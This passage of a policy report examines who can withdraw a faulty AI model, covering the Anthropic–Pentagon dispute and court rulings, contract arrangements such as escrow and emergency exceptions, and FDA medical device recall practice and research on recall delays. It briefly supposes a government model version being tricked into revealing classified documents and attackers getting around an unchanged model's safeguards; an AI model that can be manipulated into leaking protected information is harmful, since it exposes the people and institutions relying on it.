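For the same reasons, Anthropic could not have withdrawn a faulty Claude Gov either. If it discovered that a version could be tricked into revealing classified documents, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, but the old version would run until the Pentagon or a contractor switched it off. Anthropic would also be less likely to discover such a fault, because it cannot see how the model behaves when the Pentagon uses it. The Pentagon therefore already had much of the protection that NSPM-11 later demanded, along with the responsibility for withdrawing a faulty model.

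### Why the appeals court upheld the ban

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 procurement security law with a broader definition of risk. The court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. Unlike Lin, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

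The majority found a risk without relying on a kill switch. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A customer can keep an old copy out of the developer's reach, but it depends on the developer again when it wants a better one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he had already suggested putting aside the kill switch at the hearing in May, because the Pentagon would still be worried that the model was unpredictable.

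The majority also held that good intentions are no defence. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny. This could matter for safety repairs, because a developer that retrains a model to refuse a dangerous kind of request stops it doing something it used to do. The Pentagon would presumably welcome the repair of a flaw that both sides recognised. If they disagreed about whether it was a flaw, a developer that went ahead might risk its defence business. The case was about limits on use, so the court did not have to decide how its reasoning applies to a safety withdrawal.

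Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion and deceit because the words around it in the law include "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA complains on behalf of the technology industry that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

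On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling may therefore not last.

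### Allied governments have less protection

Governments allied with the United States also depend on American models, and they have less influence over the companies that make them. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 cut off allies' access to Claude Mythos 5 as well. A promise of continued access from Anthropic would not have helped, because the company could not lawfully have kept it once the order arrived.

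NSPM-11's rule protects systems that US personnel rely on, and the only instruction about allies in its public text is to work with them on threats from foreign AI. It therefore gives allied governments no assurance against a sudden cut-off. To be protected from one, an ally needs either a commitment from the US government or a model running on its own machines. An open-weight model would work, although the best ones are some months behind the strongest closed models, and the ally would have to monitor it for faults itself.

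### What the possible compromises would do to withdrawal

Customers mostly need protection against a developer that switches a model off for reasons other than safety, such as a dispute over terms or the cost of running an old version. A guarantee limited to those cases adds little risk, because nobody is in danger while the developer waits. The more the guarantee also covers faulty models, the longer they can stay in use. How quickly a model can be withdrawn depends on who controls the machines it runs on.

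| Arrangement | Who could withdraw a faulty model | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | The developer, after giving notice; the customer, for its own use | When the notice runs out; at once for the customer |
| Frozen copy held by the customer | Only the customer | Whenever the customer notices and decides, with no upper limit |
| Weights in escrow | The developer, until the customer receives the weights; after that, only the customer | Within hours before release; no upper limit afterwards |
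| Guarantee with an emergency exception | The developer, if it meets the contract's conditions | Within hours, or longer if it has to prove the danger first |

#### Notice periods

The government's break with Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much notice customers need. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems within a week. The Pentagon allowed its departments up to 180 days. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while calling it a security risk.

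Switching a model off is also quicker than replacing it. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to work out what depended on the model and look for alternatives. A clause requiring six months' notice might suit a customer like the Pentagon when a developer wants to end a contract, but it could also keep a dangerous model running for six months after the developer tried to remove it.

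#### Frozen copies

A copy under the customer's control gives the strongest continuity but leaves the developer no way to withdraw it. Anthropic gave evidence that a deployed model stays the same and cannot degrade by itself, but an unchanged model can still become unsafe. The sepsis model at the University of Michigan became a problem when the hospital's patients changed, and attackers can find new ways around an unchanged model's safeguards.

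The developer may learn of a fault before a customer with a frozen copy does, because it hears from its other customers. The customer should therefore have to accept warnings from the developer and name somebody with the authority to act on them at any hour.

#### Escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party keeps a copy of the product and releases it to the customer if certain events occur, such as the developer's bankruptcy. For an AI model, the third party would need to hold the weights as well as the source code, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights. The customer would also need suitable computers, the software that runs the model and people who can operate it. Each stored copy gives thieves another target, which is a serious drawback for a model that can break into other systems.

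The hardest part is deciding which events trigger a release. If the customer receives the weights whenever the developer stops the service, a developer that withdraws a dangerous model will hand over a copy it can never switch off. The contract would therefore have to exclude withdrawals for safety. The customer might then suspect that the safety reason was an excuse, and would have no model while the two sides argued.

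#### Emergency exceptions

An emergency exception can let the developer switch off a dangerous model despite having promised to keep it available. The exception's value depends on who decides that there is an emergency. If the developer decides alone, it could describe a policy disagreement as a safety problem. If the customer has to consent, the exception adds nothing to the customer's existing ability to stop using the model.

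The two sides had already argued over another kind of exception, to Anthropic's limits on use. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get one. He later described this as Anthropic seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain". No military wants an operation to depend on reaching a supplier by phone, even a reasonable supplier.

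A workable exception would probably let the developer suspend the model immediately for most users if it had the kinds of evidence specified in the contract. The customer could keep the model running for specific missions if a named official accepted the risk in writing. Most users would then lose a faulty model within hours, and the few still using it would know about the fault. This works only where the developer still runs the service or can otherwise suspend it, which NSPM-11 appears to rule out for US military systems without official approval.

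## How do medical device recalls divide authority?

A contract can settle in advance who may stop a faulty AI model, but only for the organisations that sign it. US law settles a similar question for the whole medical device industry. The manufacturer, the nearest equivalent of an AI developer, normally decides whether to recall a faulty device and carries out the recall. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grades and supervises the recall, and in serious cases it can order one if the manufacturer refuses. Hospitals find the affected devices and follow the manufacturer's instructions. The FDA ordered none of the 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

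### From the first decision to the closed file

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) describes how a typical recall runs, although some of the steps can overlap:

1. The manufacturer decides to remove or correct the device. It writes a recall strategy, which sets out whom it will notify, how, and whether the public needs a warning.
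2. The manufacturer reports to the FDA within 10 working days of starting, if it acted to reduce a health risk or to remedy a legal violation that may present one.
3. The manufacturer notifies its customers and arranges to collect or repair the devices.
4. The FDA evaluates the health hazard and assigns the recall a class.
5. The FDA oversees the work. It can read the manufacturer's progress reports, and it can contact hospitals to check that they received the notice and acted on it.
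6. The manufacturer completes the recall when it has recovered every device it could reasonably expect to get back, or has finished the repairs.
7. The FDA terminates the recall once it agrees that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts.

The 10 working days start when the manufacturer begins the recall, not when it learns of the fault. A company that knows about a failing pump for a year before recalling it can still meet this deadline. It must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, so the FDA may learn of the problem earlier. But the agency receives 2 to 4 million such reports a year, and a pattern in a few dozen is easy to miss.

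Hospitals send much of their evidence to the manufacturer first. A hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but it normally reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer. It doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Doctors' offices are exempt from these rules.

Manufacturers usually don't know which patients have their devices, according to FDA's *Medical Device Recalls* (2021), so they leave it to hospitals and doctors to contact those patients. For an implant such as an artificial hip, the doctor and patient may then have to decide whether removing it is more dangerous than leaving it in.

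### The class comes after the recall has begun

The FDA's three recall classes describe how dangerous it is to use the faulty device. The examples and numbers below come from GAO's audit.

| Recall class | Health hazard | Example | Recalls, fiscal years 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Heart pump catheters that pierced the wall of the left ventricle | 350 (9%) |
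| Class II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Replacement joint parts in defective bags that exposed them to oxidation, which can make them wear out sooner | 3,468 (88%) |
| Class III | Harm is unlikely | A breathing circuit with the manufacturing date printed as the expiry date | 116 (3%) |

The FDA also grades devices by risk, but in the opposite order, so a Class III device is the riskiest kind and a Class III recall is the least serious.

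The FDA normally assigns a recall's class weeks after the manufacturer has started the recall, so the class does not trigger it. For Class I recalls that began in fiscal year 2024, classification took 32 business days on average, down from 45 in 2020. For Class III recalls, the time fell from 81 business days in 2021 to 33 in 2024. Officials told GAO that manufacturers sometimes leave required information out of their early reports, which slows the decision.

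A recall's class mainly affects how much attention it gets. FDA staff give priority to Class I recalls when they cannot supervise everything, and a second FDA office must agree before a Class I recall can be closed. The FDA lists every recall in a public database, but it posted summaries on its website for only 33 of the 1,078 recalls in 2020, mostly Class I and the more important Class II cases. Officials can issue a warning before classifying a recall if they think the warning is urgent, as they did when they told doctors to stop implanting Medtronic's HVAD heart pump.

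Trade associations complained to GAO that the FDA does not share the factors behind its classification decisions. The FDA replied that its staff will discuss a decision with any manufacturer that asks.

### When a software update is a recall

A medical device can be recalled without being collected. If an insulin pump's software miscalculates doses from the patient's glucose readings, for example, the manufacturer may be able to correct the software while patients keep their pumps, and that correction can count as a recall. Patching or rolling back an AI model may therefore be a formal recall when the model is part of a medical device.

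The FDA treats an update as a recall only if it corrects a device that broke a law the agency enforces and could act on. If a program that reads chest scans misses tumours it should have found, retraining it to fix the problem would probably be a recall. If the program already worked as promised and retraining makes it slightly better, the update is an enhancement rather than a recall.

The manufacturer is the first to decide whether a software change is a recall or an enhancement, since it knows why it made the change. Akin Gump, a law firm that advises companies on FDA matters, questions how the agency could tell the two apart when the company has not called the change a recall. According to the firm's *FDA Announces Plan to Speed Up Public Notification*, the FDA usually relies on information from the company to judge how serious a recall is.

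### Who started the 3,934 recalls?

Device law distinguishes between voluntary, requested and mandated recalls. In a voluntary recall, the manufacturer decides to act. In a requested recall, it acts because the FDA has formally asked it to, though official statistics still count the recall as voluntary. A mandated recall follows a legal order.

Manufacturers identified the problem themselves in 3,788 (96%) of the 3,934 recalls that GAO examined. In another 145, the FDA found a violation and told the manufacturer, which then recalled the device. The FDA formally requested one recall and mandated none.

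The 96% figure shows that the manufacturer usually has the evidence before the FDA does, or at least acts on it first. Hospitals and patients send complaints to the manufacturer, so many of these recalls probably began with a nurse or patient noticing a problem rather than with the manufacturer's own testing.

A manufacturer that starts its own recall controls how it is carried out. The FDA reviews the recall strategy and can recommend changes, but officials say they have no legal power to require them. In one case, a manufacturer wanted to change a device's instructions, while the FDA thought hospitals should stop using the device and send it back. The manufacturer accepted the FDA's position after emails and several teleconferences. In other cases, the FDA wanted a company to contact patients, but the company thought telling their doctors was enough.

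When a company refuses to make a public announcement, the FDA can issue its own. In *Recalls*, the industry lawyers Newberger, Mullen and Walsh (2025) see this as real leverage and say that manufacturers usually find a solution acceptable to the agency. But hospitals may then receive two different accounts of the same fault.

GAO recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, assess whether the FDA needs the power to require changes to a manufacturer's recall strategy. The department said it would consider doing so. In September 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

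### The order that officials avoid

Congress gave the FDA the power to mandate device recalls in 1990. The procedure has several steps:

1. The FDA finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. The regulations also provide for consulting the company before an order, according to Thompson (2018), in *CDRH's New PostMarket Paradigm*.
2. The FDA orders the company to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it.
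3. The company gets an opportunity for a hearing.
4. The FDA either amends the order to require a recall or cancels it.

In principle, this procedure could stop the use of a dangerous device quickly, because the order to stop using it comes before the hearing and only the order to get the devices back has to wait. But officials told GAO that the process takes a lot of time and resources. They would have to build a case that could hold up at a hearing, whereas a phone call to the manufacturer might lead to a recall that week.

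According to GAO, the FDA has used its power to order device recalls four times, most recently in 1992. The orders covered a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. *FDA Rarely Uses Its Power to Recall Dangerous Medical Devices* (Bryant, 2018) also lists a 2008 order against an MRI device made by Nebion, which GAO's count does not include. By either count, the FDA has rarely used the power in the past three decades.

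The legal test also limits when the FDA can order a recall. It is almost the same as the definition of a Class I recall, so the agency probably could not have mandated most of the 91% of recalls it put in Classes II and III. For less dangerous faults, officials have to rely on persuasion, warning letters or court action such as seizing the products.

#### What the FDA did about Philips

The FDA can issue legal orders other than a mandatory recall, and it issued one to the manufacturer Philips Respironics. In June 2021 Philips voluntarily recalled ventilators and breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea because foam inside them could break down, but many patients did not hear about the recall. On 10 March 2022 the FDA ordered Philips to notify patients and others, and its announcement called the company's efforts up to then "inadequate".

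The FDA then proposed a second order that would have required Philips to repair or replace the machines or refund their cost. It acknowledged in the proposal that Philips had a right to a hearing first. The dispute eventually led to a consent decree, a court-approved settlement that binds the company.

Philips's recall was voluntary throughout, so it is not among the FDA's mandated recalls. Counting only mandated recalls therefore understates how often the agency uses legal force. The case also shows that a manufacturer can start a recall without protecting the people who use the device. GAO notes that the FDA received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the machine between 2021 and its removal from the market in 2024, though such reports do not establish that the machine caused the deaths.

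### Is the power idle, or does the threat work?

The lack of mandated recalls could mean that the FDA is too timid to use its power, or that manufacturers give in before the agency has to use it.

Critics of the agency favour the first explanation. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry* treats the four orders since 1990 as evidence of weak oversight. Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen told Bryant that once a device is on the market, getting the FDA to remove it is "almost an insurmountable threshold". His example was Essure, a birth control implant that the FDA approved in 2002. Some users had persistent pain or a perforated uterus. The agency required a prominent warning and restricted sales in April 2018, but did not call for its withdrawal. Bayer, the manufacturer, later decided to stop selling it.

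Jodi Scott, a former FDA lawyer now at the law firm Hogan Lovells, favours the second explanation. She told Bryant that a direct request from the agency probably works 99% of the time, and much faster than going to court. Her figure is an estimate from experience, and her firm represents companies, but it fits GAO's finding that manufacturers almost always start a recall before the FDA has to order one.

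GAO's examples show how quickly manufacturers responded in three cases:

- In November 2022 the FDA sent a warning letter to a company selling diagnostic devices without approval, and asked it to remove them. It sent a formal recall request in August 2023. The company started the recall that same month.
- In 2023 an FDA inspector discovered that a company's warming blankets had burned patients and that the company had not reported the burns. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024. The company started a recall in December.
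- In 2022 the FDA told doctors about reports that a silicone breathing tube could block patients' airways. The manufacturer issued a safety notice two days later. It did not tell customers to stop using the tubes until July 2024, after it had received 77 complaints, some involving brain injury or death.

Three cases cannot show what usually happens, but these suggest that the threat works unevenly. In the first case, the manufacturer recalled its device within weeks of the FDA's formal request, but in the first two cases, warning letters led to no recall for about nine months. In the third, the manufacturer responded to publicity within days, but with a milder measure than it later thought necessary. Scott may be right that companies obey a direct request, and the critics may also be right that the FDA takes too long to make one.

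The recall statistics cannot settle the matter, because they leave out devices that officials worried about but never pressed a company to recall. The critics consider Essure an FDA failure, but these figures would not count it as one. The statistics may also miss FDA successes. If an official's question leads a company to investigate and recall a device, the database could record that the manufacturer identified the problem.

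Informal pressure can also harm companies. Thompson points out that a company gets formal due process only if the FDA moves to enforcement, such as a seizure or an injunction, and not in a voluntary recall. A manufacturer that believes its device is sound must therefore either recall it anyway or refuse and risk a public fight with its regulator. If it recalls the device, nobody has to establish whether the device was faulty. Some voluntary recalls may be false withdrawals, and GAO's figures would not show which ones.

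### Starting quickly and finishing slowly

The FDA takes much longer to close a recall than to classify it. GAO measured the whole period and the part after the manufacturer completed its work. All figures are averages in business days.

| Recall class | From start to termination | From completion to termination |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | 632 | 263 |
| Class II | 479 | 269 |
| Class III | 396 | 248 |

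A Class I recall therefore stayed open for about two and a half years on average, including roughly a year after the manufacturer considered it complete. These averages probably understate the duration, because they cover only the 1,408 recalls that the FDA had terminated. Most of the rest were still under way, and the slowest will be counted last.

The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months of its completion. GAO used a longer threshold of 90 business days, or more than four calendar months, and found that 74% of terminated recalls exceeded it. In an earlier audit of recalls from 2005 to 2009, 51% had missed the three-month goal.

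The manufacturer may have fixed every device long before a recall is terminated, so a late termination does not necessarily leave patients in danger, but it can still do harm. One trade association told GAO that patients might choose a less helpful treatment because a repaired device appears to have an unresolved recall. Newberger and colleagues add that an open recall can worry a prospective buyer of the company.

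The delays are largely due to a lack of staff. Officials told GAO that they often skip reading manufacturers' progress reports and visiting hospitals to check on a recall, because they concentrate on Class I cases and the early steps. Termination is on the "back burner". The FDA had started hiring three more people for recalls and contracted for a fourth, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the hiring, and the contract was cancelled. GAO's figures end before the large staff cuts and departures of 2025, so Newberger and colleagues expect that the shortage has worsened.

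These checks matter because the manufacturer decides when its own recall is complete. If nobody at the FDA reads the progress reports, the agency may not learn that half the hospitals never replied to the recall letter. More legal power would not solve this. Officials told GAO that they might not be able to use new powers without more resources, although authority to require clearer recall letters could save them time.

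### Early alerts

The FDA has had more success warning the public sooner. It used to publish a notice about most high-risk recalls only after classifying them, which could be months after the manufacturer wrote to its customers. On 21 November 2024 it began a trial of early alerts, which it publishes while still working out how serious the problem is. FDA's *CDRH Announces Communications Pilot to Enhance Medical Device Recall Program* (2024) describes a trial limited to five areas, including heart devices and general hospital equipment. The agency extended it to all medical devices on 29 September 2025, according to FDA's *What is an Early Alert?*.

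Two Medline cases suggest how much time early alerts save. In 2024, the FDA published a Class I notice nearly four months after Medline told customers about a fault. That December, the agency issued an early alert about a different product 14 days after Medline wrote to customers, MedTech Dive reported. GAO describes another alert issued three business days after the manufacturer began the recall.

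The FDA still issues these alerts. On 29 October 2026, it warned in *Medline Removes or Corrects All Medline Brand Beds and Accessories* (2026) of fires, overheating and the risk of patients becoming trapped or suffocating.

An early alert speeds up public notice but not the manufacturer's decision to recall. The FDA can publish one only after it learns that a company is removing or correcting a device, and it usually learns this from the company. If a manufacturer spends eight months debating whether a fault is serious, the alert is delayed by the same amount. The alert is most useful to people the manufacturer's letter did not reach, such as patients at home or a hospital that bought the device second-hand.

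An alert could also be a false alarm, because the FDA may issue it before determining that the company's action is legally a recall. Akin Gump objected that the agency might publicise a high-risk recall before evaluating the evidence. A mistaken alert would probably do less damage than a mistaken order, since hospitals could keep using the device while they investigated.

Congress has also been considering a bill that, like the early alerts, is meant to speed up recall notification. The bill, which the Office of Senator Dick Durbin (2025) announced in December 2025, would have recall information sent to the FDA electronically rather than by post.

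### Recalls of devices that contain AI

The FDA keeps a public list of authorised medical devices that use AI. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 of these devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) at least once.

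Those 60 devices accounted for 182 recall events. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, and one fault can produce several recall numbers, so the total is not a count of separate incidents. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events, and another 44 involved devices that worked slowly or stopped working.

Recalls tended to come early. Manufacturers started 43.4% of them within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the proportion for all devices that used the same route to market. Nearly all the AI devices had taken that route, known as 510(k), which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not usually require testing on patients first. The pattern is similar when counting devices instead of recalls. An estimated 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first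 year and 8.2% within five years, so about two-fifths of the devices recalled within five years had a recall in the first.

Lee and colleagues also found that 59.3% of the recalls were unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. A recall counts as unresolved until the FDA terminates it, so the figure does not show that most of the faulty AI was still in use. GAO found that the FDA had not terminated 64% of recalls across all kinds of device. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but the backlog at the FDA could explain much of the figure for AI.

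#### Software alone and software with hardware

In a later study of a similar list, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. The lower figure may be partly due to the earlier cut-off date. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days.

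Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After accounting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that the combined devices were about 4.5 times as likely to be recalled at any given time, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 10.7. One obvious explanation is that physical devices have more parts that can fail, for example when a scanner overheats.

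The most commonly reported type of problem, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices, concerned use, such as staff using a device differently from how its manufacturer expected. Responsibility for these problems may be hard to assign, because the hospital can blame unclear instructions and the manufacturer can blame the staff.

Both studies looked at whether manufacturers had tested their devices clinically before selling them. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. Ren and colleagues used a dataset from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). In that dataset, the recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one, and 7.2% for those whose public documents lacked this information. After Ren and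 colleagues accounted for other characteristics, the difference for devices with missing information could have been due to chance. Better testing probably prevents some recalls, but 43 recalled devices are too few to estimate how many.

Lee and colleagues found an even larger difference by company type. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too soon. Their devices may also have more users, who find more faults, or large companies may be more careful to label a correction as a recall.

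Neither study measured how long a company waited after it learned of a fault. Ren and colleagues counted their 458 days from authorisation, so a device could work well for 450 days and then be recalled promptly. The studies also provide little evidence about chatbots and other general-purpose models, since more than three-quarters of the 903 devices were for radiology.

The most important gap, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation, is the software updates that manufacturers never labelled as recalls. A company can often correct a program remotely, without asking hospitals to return anything. If it describes the correction as a routine improvement, the fault never enters the recall database, so these updates could explain some of the difference between software and hardware. Patients would benefit if the company fixed the fault quickly, but a hospital that had relied on the old version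 would not know to check its earlier results.

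## Why do manufacturers recall late?

Makers of medical devices and drugs take about 90 days on average to start a recall after they learn of a defect. Managers may count on doctors to spot the defect, want to know its cause before they act, or fear that a recall will hurt them and the company. Researchers have tested the first two explanations in experiments. Most of the other evidence comes from comparing past recalls, which makes it harder to tell what caused the delay.

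### How researchers measure the delay

Time to recall usually runs from the day a firm becomes aware of a defect to the day it starts the recall. The second date is fairly clear, since FDA's *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C* (2022) counts a recall as started when the firm first tells its direct customers or the public.

The start date is less reliable because the firm supplies it. The FDA asks when the firm discovered the "deficiency or possible deficiency", which leaves room for judgment, and a firm that wants to look prompt has a reason to choose a later date. If a firm receives its first complaint about an infusion pump in January, confirms a software fault in April and recalls the pump in May, its time to recall is four months counted from the complaint but one month counted from the confirmation.

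The 90-day average comes from Alex Mills, a researcher at Baruch College quoted by Carrier Management (2022). FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report* (2014) gives similar yearly averages of 86 to 99 days for fiscal years 2010 to 2012, but it counts the days until an FDA district office learned of the recall, which is normally after the recall has begun. Both averages combine firms that recall a product immediately with firms that take years.

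#### Defects that nobody recalled

Time to recall can be measured only for products that are eventually recalled, so the data omit faults that a company knew about and never acted on. This can make a careless company look faster than a careful one. The careless company might recall only obviously dangerous products, within days, while the careful one also recalls doubtful cases after months of investigation and so would have a longer average time to recall.

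Some recalls are also missing because firms did not report them. Device recalls in the FDA's records rose from 604 in fiscal year 2003 to 1,190 in 2012. More than half of the increase came from the fewer than 2% of registered firms that inspectors had cited for failing to report or document corrections and removals properly. The FDA believes these firms improved their reporting after the inspections, which suggests that earlier corrections had gone unrecorded. But almost all of them had also broken quality control rules, so they may simply have had more faults to correct.

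### Trusting the doctor and looking for the cause

The best evidence about why managers hesitate is an experiment in *The decision to recall* (Ball, Shah and Donohue, 2018), which tested how 167 managers at a large device company decided whether to recall a product. Managers were less likely to recall it if a doctor could detect the defect before using the device, and more likely to if they understood the root cause. The researchers repeated the experiment with 614 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

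A further study with 372 people from the same marketplace examined why people made these choices. When a doctor could detect the defect, people were less inclined to recall the product, mainly because they expected less harm to patients and, to a lesser extent, because of the expected cost of the recall. Cost also helped explain the effect of knowing the root cause. A firm that knows why a part fails can often limit the recall to the batches with that part.

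Managers can reasonably trust doctors to catch some defects, since a surgeon will usually notice a visibly cracked instrument and ask for another. But relying on this means assuming that every surgeon will look, even one working in a hurry at night, and the manufacturer may learn of the exceptions only after a patient has been hurt.

Managers have less excuse for waiting until they know the cause, since FDA guidance says a firm "need not delay" a voluntary recall until it has finished investigating. Shah told Today's Medical Developments that most of the managers were technically minded and wanted to know why a product had failed before taking such a costly step. The most reflective managers, who tend to check their first intuition before answering, recalled products less often than the others. Careful thinking may therefore contribute to delay, but this result is only a correlation because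 the researchers could not assign managers a way of thinking.

Because the experiment was randomised, it supports a causal claim that the studies of past recalls cannot. But all the managers worked for one company, and nobody's career or health depended on their answers. The experiment also measured willingness to recall rather than days of delay, so it cannot show how much of the 90 days these two habits explain.

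### What the people at the top have to lose

#### Share ownership

Companies recall more slowly when their chief executives own more of the shares. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (Darby, Ketchen and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2,144 device recalls by 50 listed companies from 2002 to 2015 and measured how long each firm took to recall after learning of the defect. A 2% increase in the chief executive's stake was associated with a 26-day delay, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Paper*. The slowdown was greater for severe recalls.

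This does not prove that owning shares makes executives wait. For example, a chief executive with a large stake may be a founder who waits because of great faith in the product. Darby and colleagues compared similar cases and checked whether slow recalls could be influencing ownership instead. Their result held, but such checks cannot rule out every difference between companies.

Investors also reacted worse to later recalls. An extra three weeks of delay was associated with nearly double the stock market penalty on average, though there was no significant effect for low-severity recalls. Delay may not be the whole reason, because injuries can accumulate while a company waits, and investors may be reacting to those injuries or to the lawsuits they expect.

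Executives with the most shares are the slowest to recall products, even though delay costs shareholders so much. One explanation is that they are betting they will never have to recall the product at all. The study includes only companies that eventually issued a recall, so it cannot show whether waiting is a bad bet on average. Mukherjee, one of the researchers, hopes that the results will persuade executives that "the waiting game doesn't ultimately work". The results would be more persuasive if somebody could count the companies that waited and never had to issue a recall.

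#### Blaming the last chief executive

Mills, Kevin Mayo and George Ball studied 584 voluntary recalls by 125 listed makers of consumer products between 1992 and 2016. Carrier Management reported that recalls were 77% more frequent in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later. The researchers suggest that new chief executives can blame their predecessors for the defect, while longer-serving ones would have to take the blame themselves and may let some recalls go unannounced.

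A new chief executive might also order a review that uncovers old faults, or the board might have replaced the previous chief executive because of quality problems. The study counts recalls and does not measure delay, because the US consumer product regulator does not ask firms when they learned of a defect.

#### Boards with women on them

Firms with women on their boards began Class I recalls, the most serious kind, sooner. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, by Kaitlin Wowak and three colleagues (2021), examined 4,271 recalls of drugs, devices and other medical products by 92 listed firms from 2002 to 2013. It measured time to recall from the day the firm first learned of the defect. For Class I recalls, that time was 28 days, or 35%, shorter at firms with female directors than at firms with all-male boards, according to Friedman, in *A lifesaving reason to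 have more women on boards*. One woman on the board made no difference to speed, but recalls were faster with two and faster still with three.

Harvard Kennedy School's *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* compares each firm with itself as its board changed over time. This removes the effect of anything permanent about a firm, such as the kind of product it makes, but not the effect of other changes that happened at the same time. For example, a company recovering from a scandal might appoint more women and also tighten its recall procedures, and the procedures alone could account for the 28 days.

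Firms with women on their boards also announced 120% more Class III recalls (the least serious kind), or about 12 more per firm. Device makers do not have to report these recalls to the FDA. Some of the extra recalls may therefore reflect a greater willingness to report, and some may have been unnecessary.

#### Who has to prove what

Directors rarely order a recall themselves, but they influence what managers expect to happen after recommending one. Wowak's team heard very different accounts from two firms. A vice president at one said that its recall committee had three days to prove that a recall was unnecessary, or the firm would recall the product. At the other, the committee had to prove that a recall was absolutely necessary and had no deadline. A manufacturing director there said that after a recall, male directors often asked who would be fired and how soon.

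Pay can have the same effect. Citeline's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions?* reported that one manufacturing manager could earn a bonus of up to $30,000 a year, about a quarter of his pay, for having no recalls in his product line. These are individual stories, and the researchers did not measure how common such arrangements are. The stories do describe a more direct cause of delay than the make-up of the board, and a company can change a deadline or a bonus without replacing its directors.

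A rule that favours recalling will produce more false alarms, and companies already both underreact and overreact. In research described by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, device firms were more likely to underreact when user feedback contained a clear signal and little noise, and more likely to overreact when the feedback concerned severe harm. It can also be hard to agree afterwards which mistake a company made. Ball and colleagues cite Toyota's recalls of almost ten million vehicles over unintended acceleration as perhaps unnecessary, but a later study that Ball co-wrote treats the same episode as a deadly delay.

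### Waiting for a competitor to go first

That later study, *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022), analysed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that 73% came in clusters. A cluster typically formed after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days on average, with 7.6 further recalls after the first. The first company to recall suffered a stock market penalty up to 67% larger than its followers did. That penalty grew with the time since the previous cluster, and followers gained less protection the longer they waited after the first recall.

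These results fit the idea that car makers hold back bad news until a competitor has announced some of its own. For example, Roddel (2021) reported in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* that Ford recalled cars with leaky fuel tank valves in August 2017, and that within days Honda recalled fuel tanks and Chrysler recalled oil hoses.

There were about 65 recalls a year, so many would have occurred close together by chance. To allow for this, the researchers used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event can temporarily make further events more likely. The model can show that one recall tends to be followed by others, but not why. Two car makers may have bought the same faulty part from one supplier. A competitor's recall may also prompt a company to inspect its own cars and find a fault it did not know about, so that the second recall happens sooner.

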